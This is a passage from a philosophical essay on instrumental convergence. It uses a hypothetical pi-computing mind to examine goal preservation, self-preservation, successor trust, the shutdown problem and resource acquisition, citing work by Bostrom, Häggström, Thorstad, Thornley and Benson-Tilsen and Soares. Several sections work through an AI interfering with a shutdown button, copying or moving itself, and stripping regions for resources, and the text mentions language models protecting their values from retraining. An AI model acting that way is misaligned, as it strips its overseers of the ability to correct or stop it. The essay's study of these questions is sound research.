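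A theory called the wide-scope view fits this argument. Suppose someone intends to run a marathon, believes that she has to train for it, and doesn't intend to train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways she could become coherent again on the wide-scope view. She could decide to train, give up the marathon, or stop believing that training is necessary. One objection is that these aren't equally rational, since talking herself out of the belief seems worse than the other two. But giving up the marathon seems acceptable, and that is roughly what Ronya does with the cake.

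Critics reply that the mistake happens when the agent decides to let the goal go. They adapt another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press the button. The critics say she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue but refuses to do something she knows is necessary for it.

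Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means to achieve your goal later. Marian would be irrational to throw away her paint on the first day, because on the second day she would still want a blue wall and be unable to paint it. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, the wall stays white, but she is not failing to achieve a goal because she no longer wants a blue wall.

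The critics answer that someone is means-irrational if she doesn't take the steps she can see are necessary, whether or not she reaches her goal. A person who sets off across a desert without water is irrational when she sets off, even if an unexpected storm saves her, while someone who packs enough water isn't irrational just because she dies in an earthquake. Marian didn't take the steps she could see were necessary, so on this view she was means-irrational.

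The critics have the stronger argument, at least if Marian's goal is about the wall. Throwing away the paint and losing the goal both leave the wall white, and she can foresee that equally well on the first day in both cases. Southan and colleagues' exception would make sense if she wanted never to fail at a goal while she still has it. But that is a goal about her own record, and someone could satisfy it by wanting nothing.

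Southan and colleagues have a stronger point about examples like Gandhi's. He may refuse the pill because he believes that killing is wrong, and that belief would give him a reason not to become a killer even if he didn't care about preserving his goals. Bostrom intends his thesis to cover minds with no moral beliefs, so Gandhi's refusal is poor evidence for it. The paperclip agent is a better test because it has no morals. If it judges by its present goal, it still prefers 100 paperclips to 10.

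### Preferences that protect themselves

Part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. If a goal is just an end someone intends to bring about, people abandon goals all the time without being irrational. Someone who plans to see a film tonight can change her mind over dinner, and she doesn't have to regard missing it as a loss.

By contrast, an agent with a preference about how the whole future goes has a reason to keep that preference. If it adds up u_now over every future step, any change that leads to fewer paperclips, including losing interest in them, lowers the total. This holds even though the formula has no term for staying the same.

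People have both sorts of wants. Someone who wants peace on earth wouldn't take a pill that removed that wish, because the wars would continue. But someone who craves cigarettes might gladly take a pill that removed the craving, and would consider the problem solved.

An agent must also look far enough ahead to have a reason to keep its goal. If the paperclip agent considers only the first day, it makes 10 paperclips whether or not it switches goals that evening. If it considers two days, keeping the goal gives 20 paperclips and switching gives 10. Goal preservation therefore doesn't require a long planning horizon, and any superintelligence should be able to plan two steps ahead.

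Despite the timing problem, the argument for goal preservation still holds, but only for minds that have preferences about how the future goes and judge that future by their present standard. Bostrom wanted a prediction about almost any superintelligence, however alien, but applying the narrower argument to a particular mind requires some further reason to think it will be of this type.

There are reasons to expect a superintelligence to try to preserve its goals, though none is conclusive. People seem to want to keep caring about the things they care about most. Designers who want a machine to carry out long projects have little use for one that may lose interest halfway. In experiments, some language models have already behaved as if they were protecting their present values from retraining. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose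 desires are selected at random. A mind with goal D would try to preserve that goal if "as many digits as possible" means as many as possible over all time. If it means only "calculate digits for as long as you feel like it", nothing in the goal would stop the mind from losing interest.

### Changing a goal under threat

Even a realistic agent will give up its goal if someone makes the exchange worthwhile. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. The kidnapper wants to preserve ecosystems and orders its captive to adopt the same goal. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Pretending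 to obey won't work, because the kidnapper can read the captive's source code.

The captive rewrites its goal because it expects that doing so will lead to more paperclips. Step 5 of the argument for goal preservation allows for this exception, since it claims only that changing a goal *usually* has worse results by the present goal.

The deal could be accepted even if it were barely credible. If the captive expected to make 100 paperclips by holding out, and valued each paperclip equally, it should accept whenever the promise had more than a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being true. A mind that always wanted more of one thing would be easy to manipulate with extravagant promises, unless it found some principled way to ignore them.

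Suppose an outsider offers such a deal to a mind with goal D. If the mind adopts goal R, the outsider will have 10³⁰ digits of pi, far more than the mind's rock could hold, calculated and stored elsewhere. If the mind has no better prospects, it should agree. From then on it will want to keep this very rock as it is, which is odd because it had no attachment to the rock when it made the decision.

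Bostrom describes gentler pressures of the same kind. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its agreements. It could then make keeping them a final goal and let the partners inspect its program to check. An agent may also change its goals because others like or dislike them, either to please those others or to frustrate them. Häggström cites a 2020 paper by Miller and colleagues for many more cases in which dealings with other agents lead a superintelligence to rewrite its goals.

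How often this would happen depends partly on how the mind makes decisions. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Häggström thinks the captive gives in under either theory. The captive seems not to give in under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. A kidnapper that reads the captive's code and sees that threats won't work has little to gain from making them. Such an agent could still accept a fair trade, though, and the heap of paperclips would still tempt it.

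### Changing a goal by thinking about it

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise the possibility that a superintelligence would change its goal without outside pressure because it realised the goal was bad. They are challenging the argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the forum post in which they introduced their paper, reduces that argument to two premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis.

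According to Häggström's account of the paper, Müller and Cannon think these premises rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The premise about control refers to general intelligence, which covers all human mental abilities, including ethical reasoning. The orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A mind that is good only at getting paperclips might turn everyone into paperclips, but a mind that is also far better than any human at ethics would surely notice that this is wrong.

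Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it thinking that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't imagine it thinking that killing all humans would be bad in itself, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They see no reason why a mind that can work out everything relevant to winning wouldn't also ask whether winning matters.

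Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would keep its goals has to explain what would stop it from reflecting on them, revising them and acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon offer four options: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can do any thinking that people can, and the last because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts towards. He expects a superintelligence to reflect at least sometimes, although how often might depend on its design.

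His main claim is that a superintelligence that reflected on its goals would rarely revise them. To decide whether one goal is better than another, a mind needs a standard, and until it has decided, its standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which of the two goals would lead to more paperclips, and in most situations that is the goal it already has.

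He addresses the Go player's missing thoughts by distinguishing between understanding a claim and accepting it. The Go player can understand the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, just as people can understand the claim that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. Intelligence also involves rejecting false claims. If "utility" means games won, and the killings wouldn't change that number, their utility is zero and the claim is false.

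The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that", rather than simply to maximise paperclips.

This answer is correct by definition, but it makes goal preservation harder to test. If every change of goal reveals a more complicated goal that was there all along, then no superintelligence could count as having changed its goal through reflection. Saying that it will keep its goal would then be as uninformative as saying that a rock maximizes a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the rock does. To make a prediction, we have to identify the goal beforehand, for example by reading the program. If we find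 only a rule that ranks outcomes by digits of pi, and nothing about worthier goals, then Häggström's reasoning gives us reason to expect that the mind will keep that goal.

Müller and Cannon's argument would be stronger if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, were correct. "Killing all humans is bad" might then be a fact that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. Häggström accepts that moral realism leaves some questions about his argument open, but he still thinks the case for existential risk should be taken seriously.

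But a moral discovery wouldn't necessarily change the mind's goal. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, the Go player could know that killing is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, Bostrom points out that a strong enough desire might override them. He adds that a mind could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. Müller and Cannon can reply that such a mind wouldn't have general intelligence in their sense. They may be right about the term, but the mind could still be powerful enough to control what happens.

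People do change their goals after reflection. Häggström attributes this more to confusion than to superior intelligence. In his view, people lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones until something feels right. Bostrom similarly suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what those values are.

Both of them contrast people with a machine that knows exactly what it wants, which is reasonable if someone wrote its goal into the program as an explicit rule. A machine that acquired its goals through training might be more like people. If the mind in the rock had learned to calculate pi without ever having a precise goal, it might wonder whether it wanted the digits themselves or an understanding of the pattern behind them. It couldn't use its present goal to decide, because that goal would itself be in doubt.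 Such a mind might stop calculating and start looking for proofs, and there would be no clear answer to whether it had kept its old goal or found a new one.

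## Whether it would keep its body

A mind that protects goal D still has to decide what to do about the kilogram of rock it runs on. If the rock breaks, the calculation stops, so the mind has a reason to protect the rock. The usual argument for self-preservation as an instrumental goal is that an agent that no longer exists can't work towards anything, so most final goals give it a reason to go on existing.

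The argument doesn't give an AI a reason to keep its original body, though. Goal D needs something that calculates pi, and a computer across the room would do that as well as the rock. Arbital treats self-preservation as a special case of the wider strategy of making sure that intelligences with similar goals exist in the future. Arbital's default prediction is that an AI would build other agents with the same goals. Those agents wouldn't need the same type of body.

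A mind with goal D would guard its rock much as a strong chess program guards its pawns. In Arbital's example, the program usually protects its pawns but gives one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely.

### Staying, copying and moving

Suppose the mind produces 1 unit of digits a year in the rock, and every year there is a 1% chance that something destroys the rock. Its expected output is

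1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / 0.01 = 100 units

A new body would produce 1,000 units a year with a yearly risk of only 0.1%, for an expected output of 1,000 / 0.001 = 1,000,000 units. If the mind moves and the move fails, it produces nothing more. So if p is the probability of success, moving pays when

p × 1,000,000 > 100

or whenever success is likelier than 1 in 10,000. Hardly any person would board a plane with those odds, but a mind with goal D loses only the 100 units it would have produced at home.

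This assumes that the mind values every digit equally. Suppose it already has 1 unit stored and cares about the number of zeros in its total. Staying then scores about 2, a successful move scores about 6, and a failed move scores 0, so it should move only if the chance of success is above one third.

Copying is better than moving if the mind can leave the original running. The rock keeps running even if the copy fails, so copying is worth about 100 + 1,000,000p, which is more than staying is worth for any p above zero, ignoring the resources needed to make the copy. Goal D doesn't specify who does the calculating, so the mind has no reason to care whether the copy would be the same mind.

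With the same numbers, the best choice for goal T is nearly the opposite. Suppose the mind would need a year to finish the trillion digits in the rock. It would have a 99% chance of finishing if it stayed there. In the new body it would finish in about nine hours, with almost no chance of failure in that time, so moving helps only if the move is more than about 99% likely to succeed. A copy would still be useful as a backup.

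A mind with goal R protects the rock as a thing to look after, whether or not it lives there. Moving out would mean erasing its program from the rock, which would change the rock. It might do better to put a copy in a nearby computer with a camera and an arm, and leave the original undisturbed. (A final attachment to *being* a rock would be a different goal.)

| Goal | Stay | Copy | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
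| D | Expects 100 units | Adds up to 1,000,000 expected units | Pays above a 1 in 10,000 chance of success |
| T | 99% chance of finishing | Provides a backup | Pays above about a 99% chance of success |
| R | Guards the rock from inside | Adds an outside guard | Changes the rock |

### A successor with altered goals

The worst outcome considered so far is a successor that does nothing. A successor that works well but whose goals no longer involve pi could be much worse.

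Suppose that other machines elsewhere are also calculating digits and will produce 10 billion units between them. A successor with altered goals would take them apart for its own purposes. Let q be the probability that the goals change in the move, and suppose that otherwise the move succeeds. Moving is then worth

(1 − q) × 1,000,000 − q × 10,000,000,000

compared with 100 for staying. Moving now pays only if q is below about 1 in 10,000. In the first calculation, the mind should have moved even if it was 99.98% sure of failing. Now it should stay unless it is at least 99.99% sure that its goal will survive.

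Leaving the original in the rock barely helps, because an altered copy could do the same damage. But if there are no other machines, an altered copy can destroy at most the rock's own 100 units, so copying is worthwhile unless an altered copy is at least 10,000 times as likely as a faithful one. A mind can therefore take much greater risks with its successors if it has only one rock to lose than if it has a large operation.

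The mind could also test the new body before moving. A year's delay carries a 1% chance that the rock breaks before the mind gets out. Leaving aside the harm that an altered successor might do, a year of testing is worth it if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1% of its current value, for example from 50% to above 50.5%.

### Why it is hard to trust a successor

Tests are less informative when the successor is more intelligent than the mind testing it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the problem to royal succession. Each agent has all the power in a different sense, the first because it decides what its successor will be like and the successor because it is much more intelligent. The first agent therefore has to trust the successor to pursue the right goal without being able to predict what it will do. People do a mild version of this when they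 plan a route through an unfamiliar city but leave the individual steps to their future selves.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of the problem, in which an agent acts only on proof. The difficulty comes about like this:

1. The agent does something only after it has proved that doing so serves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof.
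3. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to prove that *whatever* the successor proves will be true.
4. The two use the same system, so this amounts to proving that its own system never proves anything false.
5. No consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that about itself.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) places the extra difficulty in step 3. Approving one action that another agent has already judged safe is a much smaller commitment than approving every judgement that agent might make.

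Step 5 follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

To guarantee that everything it proves is true, a system would have to prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, which is false. So a system that can guarantee all its own proofs is inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

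One way around it is to give the successor a weaker system of proof, which the first agent can show to be sound. But each later successor then needs a still weaker system, and eventually the system can't be weakened any further. *Paradoxes of rational agency* discusses two ways to construct an endless chain of agents whose power of proof never falls below a set level, and calls them clever but of "a nonstandard flavor". It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The mind in the rock could do this by approving each calculation the new machine proposes, but that would slow the new machine down.

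Others have found partial solutions. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes proof-based agents that can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two that avoid it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results up to 2019 covered only limited types of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. An agent with goal T, which has a fixed target, is closer to that type than an agent with goal D.

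An agent that trusts its future self without any reason may also put a task off forever, because it can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. A mind with goal D might decide every January to leave the rock next year, confident that its future self will go, and still be there when the rock breaks.

The difficulty of verifying a successor doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to keep its current body. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent's future self is another part of its environment, so there is no deep difference between building a successor with the same goals and keeping its own goals stable. A mind that keeps its body and goes on learning for a century will also become something its present self can't verify, so if it insisted on proof, it couldn't approve of keeping its body either.

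A mind that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof of that kind. Even with 10 billion units at stake, strong evidence that the risk of altered goals was below 1 in 10,000 would be enough. An exact copy of the program is also easier to trust than a cleverer successor, because the mind can compare the copy with the original bit by bit. It would still have to trust the new hardware and its own reasoning, but it already relies on that reasoning in the rock.

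### The anvil

A mind can protect its hardware on purpose only if it knows that it depends on hardware. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, doesn't represent that dependence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as outside the world, sending actions in and receiving observations and rewards back. They compare it to a person playing a video game, where events on the screen can kill the player's character but can't alter the player's brain.

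If engineers built an approximation of AIXI and gave it a robot arm, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, explains why. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and outputs observations. These programs can describe any number of strange worlds, but in all of them something outside the world keeps choosing AIXI's actions, so AIXI can't consider the possibility that its future choices depend on a breakable object.

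Adding that possibility is difficult. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, and AIXI itself is too complex to be part of any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about two such agents that meet. Each agent's true environment then contains an AIXI, so neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment, and the usual guarantees about how well each agent learns no longer apply.

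The dialogue considers several simpler repairs:

- Engineers could add a sensor that scans the machine's own transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings, but it would still be sure that damage to the transistors couldn't corrupt its memory.
- They could punish it a little whenever it lifts the anvil. They can't wait until the anvil has fallen, because by then, as *The Problem with AIXI* notes, it is too late for punishment. But AIXI might notice that the punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button, and try again when nobody is watching.
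- They could add death to its hypotheses, as a signal that never stops once it starts. AIXI prefers simple hypotheses, and "everything so far, and then death forever" is always more complex than some hypothesis on which the ordinary signals continue. The dialogue compares this to someone who keeps burning himself on a toaster. He has learned that toasters hurt, but not that the universe will end if he makes toast.

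Some readers of the dialogue weren't convinced. One had discussed the problem with Marcus Hutter, AIXI's inventor, and reported that Hutter thought it wouldn't matter in practice, because the agent would watch its body through its camera and build a model of it. Another imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different places. Each time someone destroyed a machine, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it might learn to protect the rest. However, one of the speakers in the dialogue argues that AIXI could value its influence on the world and still not preserve its body, since it might expect to lift heavier things by telepathy once its clumsy robot body was out of the way.

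The readers are right that a mind doesn't need a correct theory of death to avoid anvils, and children learn to avoid many hazards long before they understand brains. But a mind that protects its machine only because it has learned a list of hazards would be unreliable when it met a new one, such as an offer to replace half its memory.

Wyeth and Hutter analysed a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. They proved that this version can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it if an adversary chooses the actions. After a standard correction to its probabilities, it does learn any deterministic world. They don't know how well it would do if it chose its own actions. They think more highly of another version, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. But that version assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't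 clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

The mind in the rock could therefore be brilliant at prediction and fail to protect itself. If it were dualistic, it could foresee the hammer's path exactly and still expect to go on calculating after the blow. It would also be unlikely to enlarge or improve its body for the right reasons, because it wouldn't understand that different hardware would lead it to make different choices. A superintelligence that rebuilt itself successfully would presumably have overcome this confusion.

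### A proof that leaving is pointless

An agent that does treat itself as part of the world can run into another problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either $5 or $10. It spends some time searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

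Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Suppose P were provable. The agent would find the proof and take the $5. It would then not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, whatever comes after it. So P would be true. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5.

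If staying in the rock is like taking the $5 and moving is like taking the $10, a mind of this kind would stay in the rock. It would have a valid proof that moving produces no digits, but only because it wasn't going to move. More thinking wouldn't correct the mistake. People manage to take the $10, although Demski and Garrabrant know of no satisfactory theory of how. The mistake is therefore a fault in one way of making decisions, and weak grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

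### Shutting down

Switching the rock off would stop the calculation as surely as a hammer, so the argument for self-preservation seems to imply that a mind would resist this too. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the argument out in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to pursue self-preservation.
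3. So for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the first step considers one goal at a time, while a real agent may have many. Suppose the mind in the rock wants digits but also wants to respect the wishes of the geologist who owns the rock. She asks it to shut down. Resisting would gain it digits it values at 100 units, but it would count the disrespect as a loss of 500, so it complies, even though survival would have helped with one of its goals. To get from step 1 to step 2, we need to know what else the agent wants and how much weight it gives to each goal.

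This is a fair objection to the three steps. It is less of a problem for Arbital's definition of convergence, which covers whole utility functions, including every goal and its weight. But applying that definition requires another difficult judgment, whether most such functions favour survival, and a count of all possible functions may be a poor guide to the ones engineers build. The objection doesn't help the geologist if the mind's only goal is D.

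Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that it would be hard to switch off an AI whose actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. To support that claim, the argument has to cover situations in which the AI's survival leads to catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, obviously including those that involve human welfare, though it might not set back D.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more exact result about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As Thorstad presents it, the proof makes six assumptions:

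- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards.

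Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

For example, suppose the mind with goal D expects 100 more units if the button stays unpressed and none if someone presses it. The chance of a press is 50% if the mind does nothing, 10% if it interferes, and 90% if it encourages the geologist to press it. The mind expects 90 units from interfering, 50 from doing nothing, and 10 from encouraging her, so it interferes. A mind that wanted to stop would rank the three options in the reverse order. A mind with goal T that was certain it had finished would like both outcomes equally, and the theorem doesn't predict what it would do.

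The theorem shows how preferences about the future turn into behaviour around a shutdown button, but not how many agents prefer to keep running. It also concerns only one button, and the mind may have copies elsewhere. Arbital warns that if designers simply give an AI a preference for having an off-switch, it may still build successors without one.

Thorstad adds that the basic set-up leaves out a person's request that the agent stop. He compares this with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but would rather drop it once Thorstad has told him to. Similarly, a request to shut down might change an agent's preferences. The request is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind ignoring it, which breaks the sixth assumption.

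Both effects depend on what the agent cares about. A mind whose only goal is D can use the request only as evidence about digits. It has a reason to let the geologist make a repair if she has noticed a fault that is corrupting the results, but not if she is worried about the electricity bill.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to estimate how common resistance to shutdown would be among trained agents. In training, an agent learns to act on some reward function, a rule that scores the states it can reach. They suppose that the agent then faces a choice unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or go on to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the score for shutdown with the score for one of the states the agent can keep returning to gives a reward function that doesn't, provided the agent cares enough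 about the distant future. With 99 such states, no more than about 1 in 100 of the possible reward functions would favour shutdown.

This would settle the question if all reward functions that fit the training were equally likely, as the result assumes. Thorstad rejects that assumption with the example of an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will almost certainly not steal the albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before. Training similarly affects what AI systems do in new situations, so we can infer little about what they will choose from the number of conceivable alternatives. Thorstad is right about the assumption, but his argument doesn't show that training will produce the right attitude to shutdown, because an agent could also learn from experience that finishing the task is what matters.

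Engineers could instead try to remove the preference for a longer life. In a 2026 paper, Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has, but picks at random between a short life and a long one. In one game that Thorstad describes, the agent can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained by Cullen's method presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a million coins.

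Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety, because longer lives are often more useful. A mind with goal D and this training would have no preference between 100 years in the rock and 1,000 years in a faster body. It might stay or go, and neither choice would show that it was attached to the rock.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), which considers agents whose final goal is to be shut down. If Thornley's assumptions hold, such an agent will try to get the button pressed. One coherent goal of this kind is enough to prove that survival isn't useful for every final goal, but not that such goals are common. The agent might still protect its rock for a while if it needed time to reach the button. If it couldn't reach the button, it might frighten the geologist into pressing it. It would also have a reason not to copy itself into a better body,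 at least if a surviving copy meant it hadn't really shut down.

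## Whether it would seek more matter and energy

However well it protects its body, a mind with goal D will eventually fill its kilogram of rock with digits, and the next one will have to go somewhere else. The argument that a superintelligence would go looking for more matter and energy has three premises:

1. Most goals are easier to achieve with more means.
2. Matter and energy are means to almost anything, because they can become computers, machines, fuel or shelter.
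3. A superintelligence could get them cheaply.

So most superintelligences would gather matter and energy for as long as they could get more and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare resources to petrol, which almost every driver has to stop for at some point, whatever their destination. The superintelligence they imagine cares about hundreds, thousands or even millions of strange things, and some of these preferences are open-ended, so no amount would ever satisfy them. They expect it to want the stars as resources, and to prefer not to share them with another superintelligence.

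A mind like this needs only one open-ended preference to have a use for more matter. If each preference had a 1% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, a mind with 100 preferences would have a 63% chance of having at least one, and a mind with 10,000 would almost certainly have at least one. But the same mind might also have a preference for leaving something alone, and the argument doesn't show which preference it would act on.

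### Three conclusions

The argument can lead to three conclusions: that resources are useful for most goals, that agents will seek them, and, most strongly, that agents will seek them without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates similar claims about power and illustrates them with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people wouldn't enjoy it.

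Thorstad's strongest claim is about catastrophe. He asks whether a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. That isn't quite the same as pursuing power without limit, because an agent could stop at the edge of the solar system and still leave people with nothing to live on.

Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily seek something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what pursuing it would require, the risks and the alternatives.

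He also questions the premise that a superintelligence could get resources at low cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. If a superintelligence's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk, which is a serious cost.

This is a good reason not to make claims about what a mind gives up by an action before knowing its goal. Once we know the goal, we can measure the loss. A mind with goal D that builds a solar panel gives up the digits it could have calculated with the same time and energy. If the panel returns a hundred times the energy used to build it, that loss is small by the standard of D.

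### Stripping a region it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out mathematically when an agent would leave part of the world alone. Their model has four main features:

- The universe consists of separate regions, and each region is in some state.
- At each step, the agent takes one action in every region. Some actions are available only if it assigns resources to that region. An action can use resources up, return them or produce new ones.
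- "Resources" means more than fuel. A technology can count as a resource that converts other resources into more useful ones, and a spacecraft can count as one that makes actions possible in distant regions.
- Each region gets a score for its final state, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent picks the plan with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every final state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns everything it borrows and also produces something new. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually supply more energy than it takes to build them.

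Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the resources from it would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. Let u be the highest score the agent could get in all the other regions with no help from this one. A plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, while a plan that harvests it can score more. The region's own score is the same either way, so a plan that takes nothing can't be optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult.

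Suppose harvesting a region takes 10 units of energy and yields 1,000, for a net gain of 990. The mind in the rock starts with 50 units, and each unit is enough to compute 25 billion digits of pi or to guard a rock for one year.

| Goal | If it leaves the region alone | If it harvests the region | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.25 trillion digits | 26 trillion digits | Harvest |
| T | Finishes, with 10 units left | Finishes, with 1,000 units left | Either |
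| R | Guards its rock for 50 years | Guards its rock for 1,040 years | Harvest |

A mind with goal T needs only 40 units, so it can finish without touching the region. The theorem doesn't predict whether it will. If it had started with 30 units, it would have fallen short and had to harvest. More surprisingly, a mind with goal R, which cares only about one rock, strips the land around the rock to keep its guard going. It would spare the region only if the region contained the rock.

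Caring a little about a region doesn't protect it either. Suppose the mind with goal D also likes the wildlife there, and would give up 5 trillion digits to leave it undisturbed. Harvesting the region gains 24.75 trillion digits, so the mind would still do it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove in general that the agent takes the resources whenever it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region itself.

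An agent that cares a lot about a region may still change it. In a toy world that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s, 1s and Xs, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which leaves an X. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and values them more in some regions than in others.

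If the agent is indifferent to a region, it burns every 0 and 1 there for energy, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on. If it values a region, it rebuilds it to suit its preferences, leaving at most one 0, and everything else ends up as a 1 or an X. In this toy world the agent has no reason to leave either kind of region alone, so anyone living there who had liked the original pattern would lose it.

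Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a richer region elsewhere gives a superintelligence no reason to skip one that also yields a net gain. This is their answer to people who expect it to ignore the Earth because space contains so much more energy. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it hold about 10⁸ joules on average. In the example above, if another region yielded a million units, the mind with goal D would harvest both regions.

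That answer depends on the model's simplifying assumption that the agent can act everywhere at once. An agent with one robot arm would have to choose where to start, and time spent on a poor region would delay work on a rich one. The model also scores only final outcomes, so it can't easily represent an agent that considers it wrong to take other people's property. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is separate from the universe it acts on, and that it always finds the best plan, which no real agent could do. They think a real agent that roughly maximises its utility would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how.

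Within those limits, the theorem gives good reason to think that an agent's indifference to a region would not protect that region. But it starts from a given utility function, so it can't establish how many possible minds would want what the region contains.

### Counting goals

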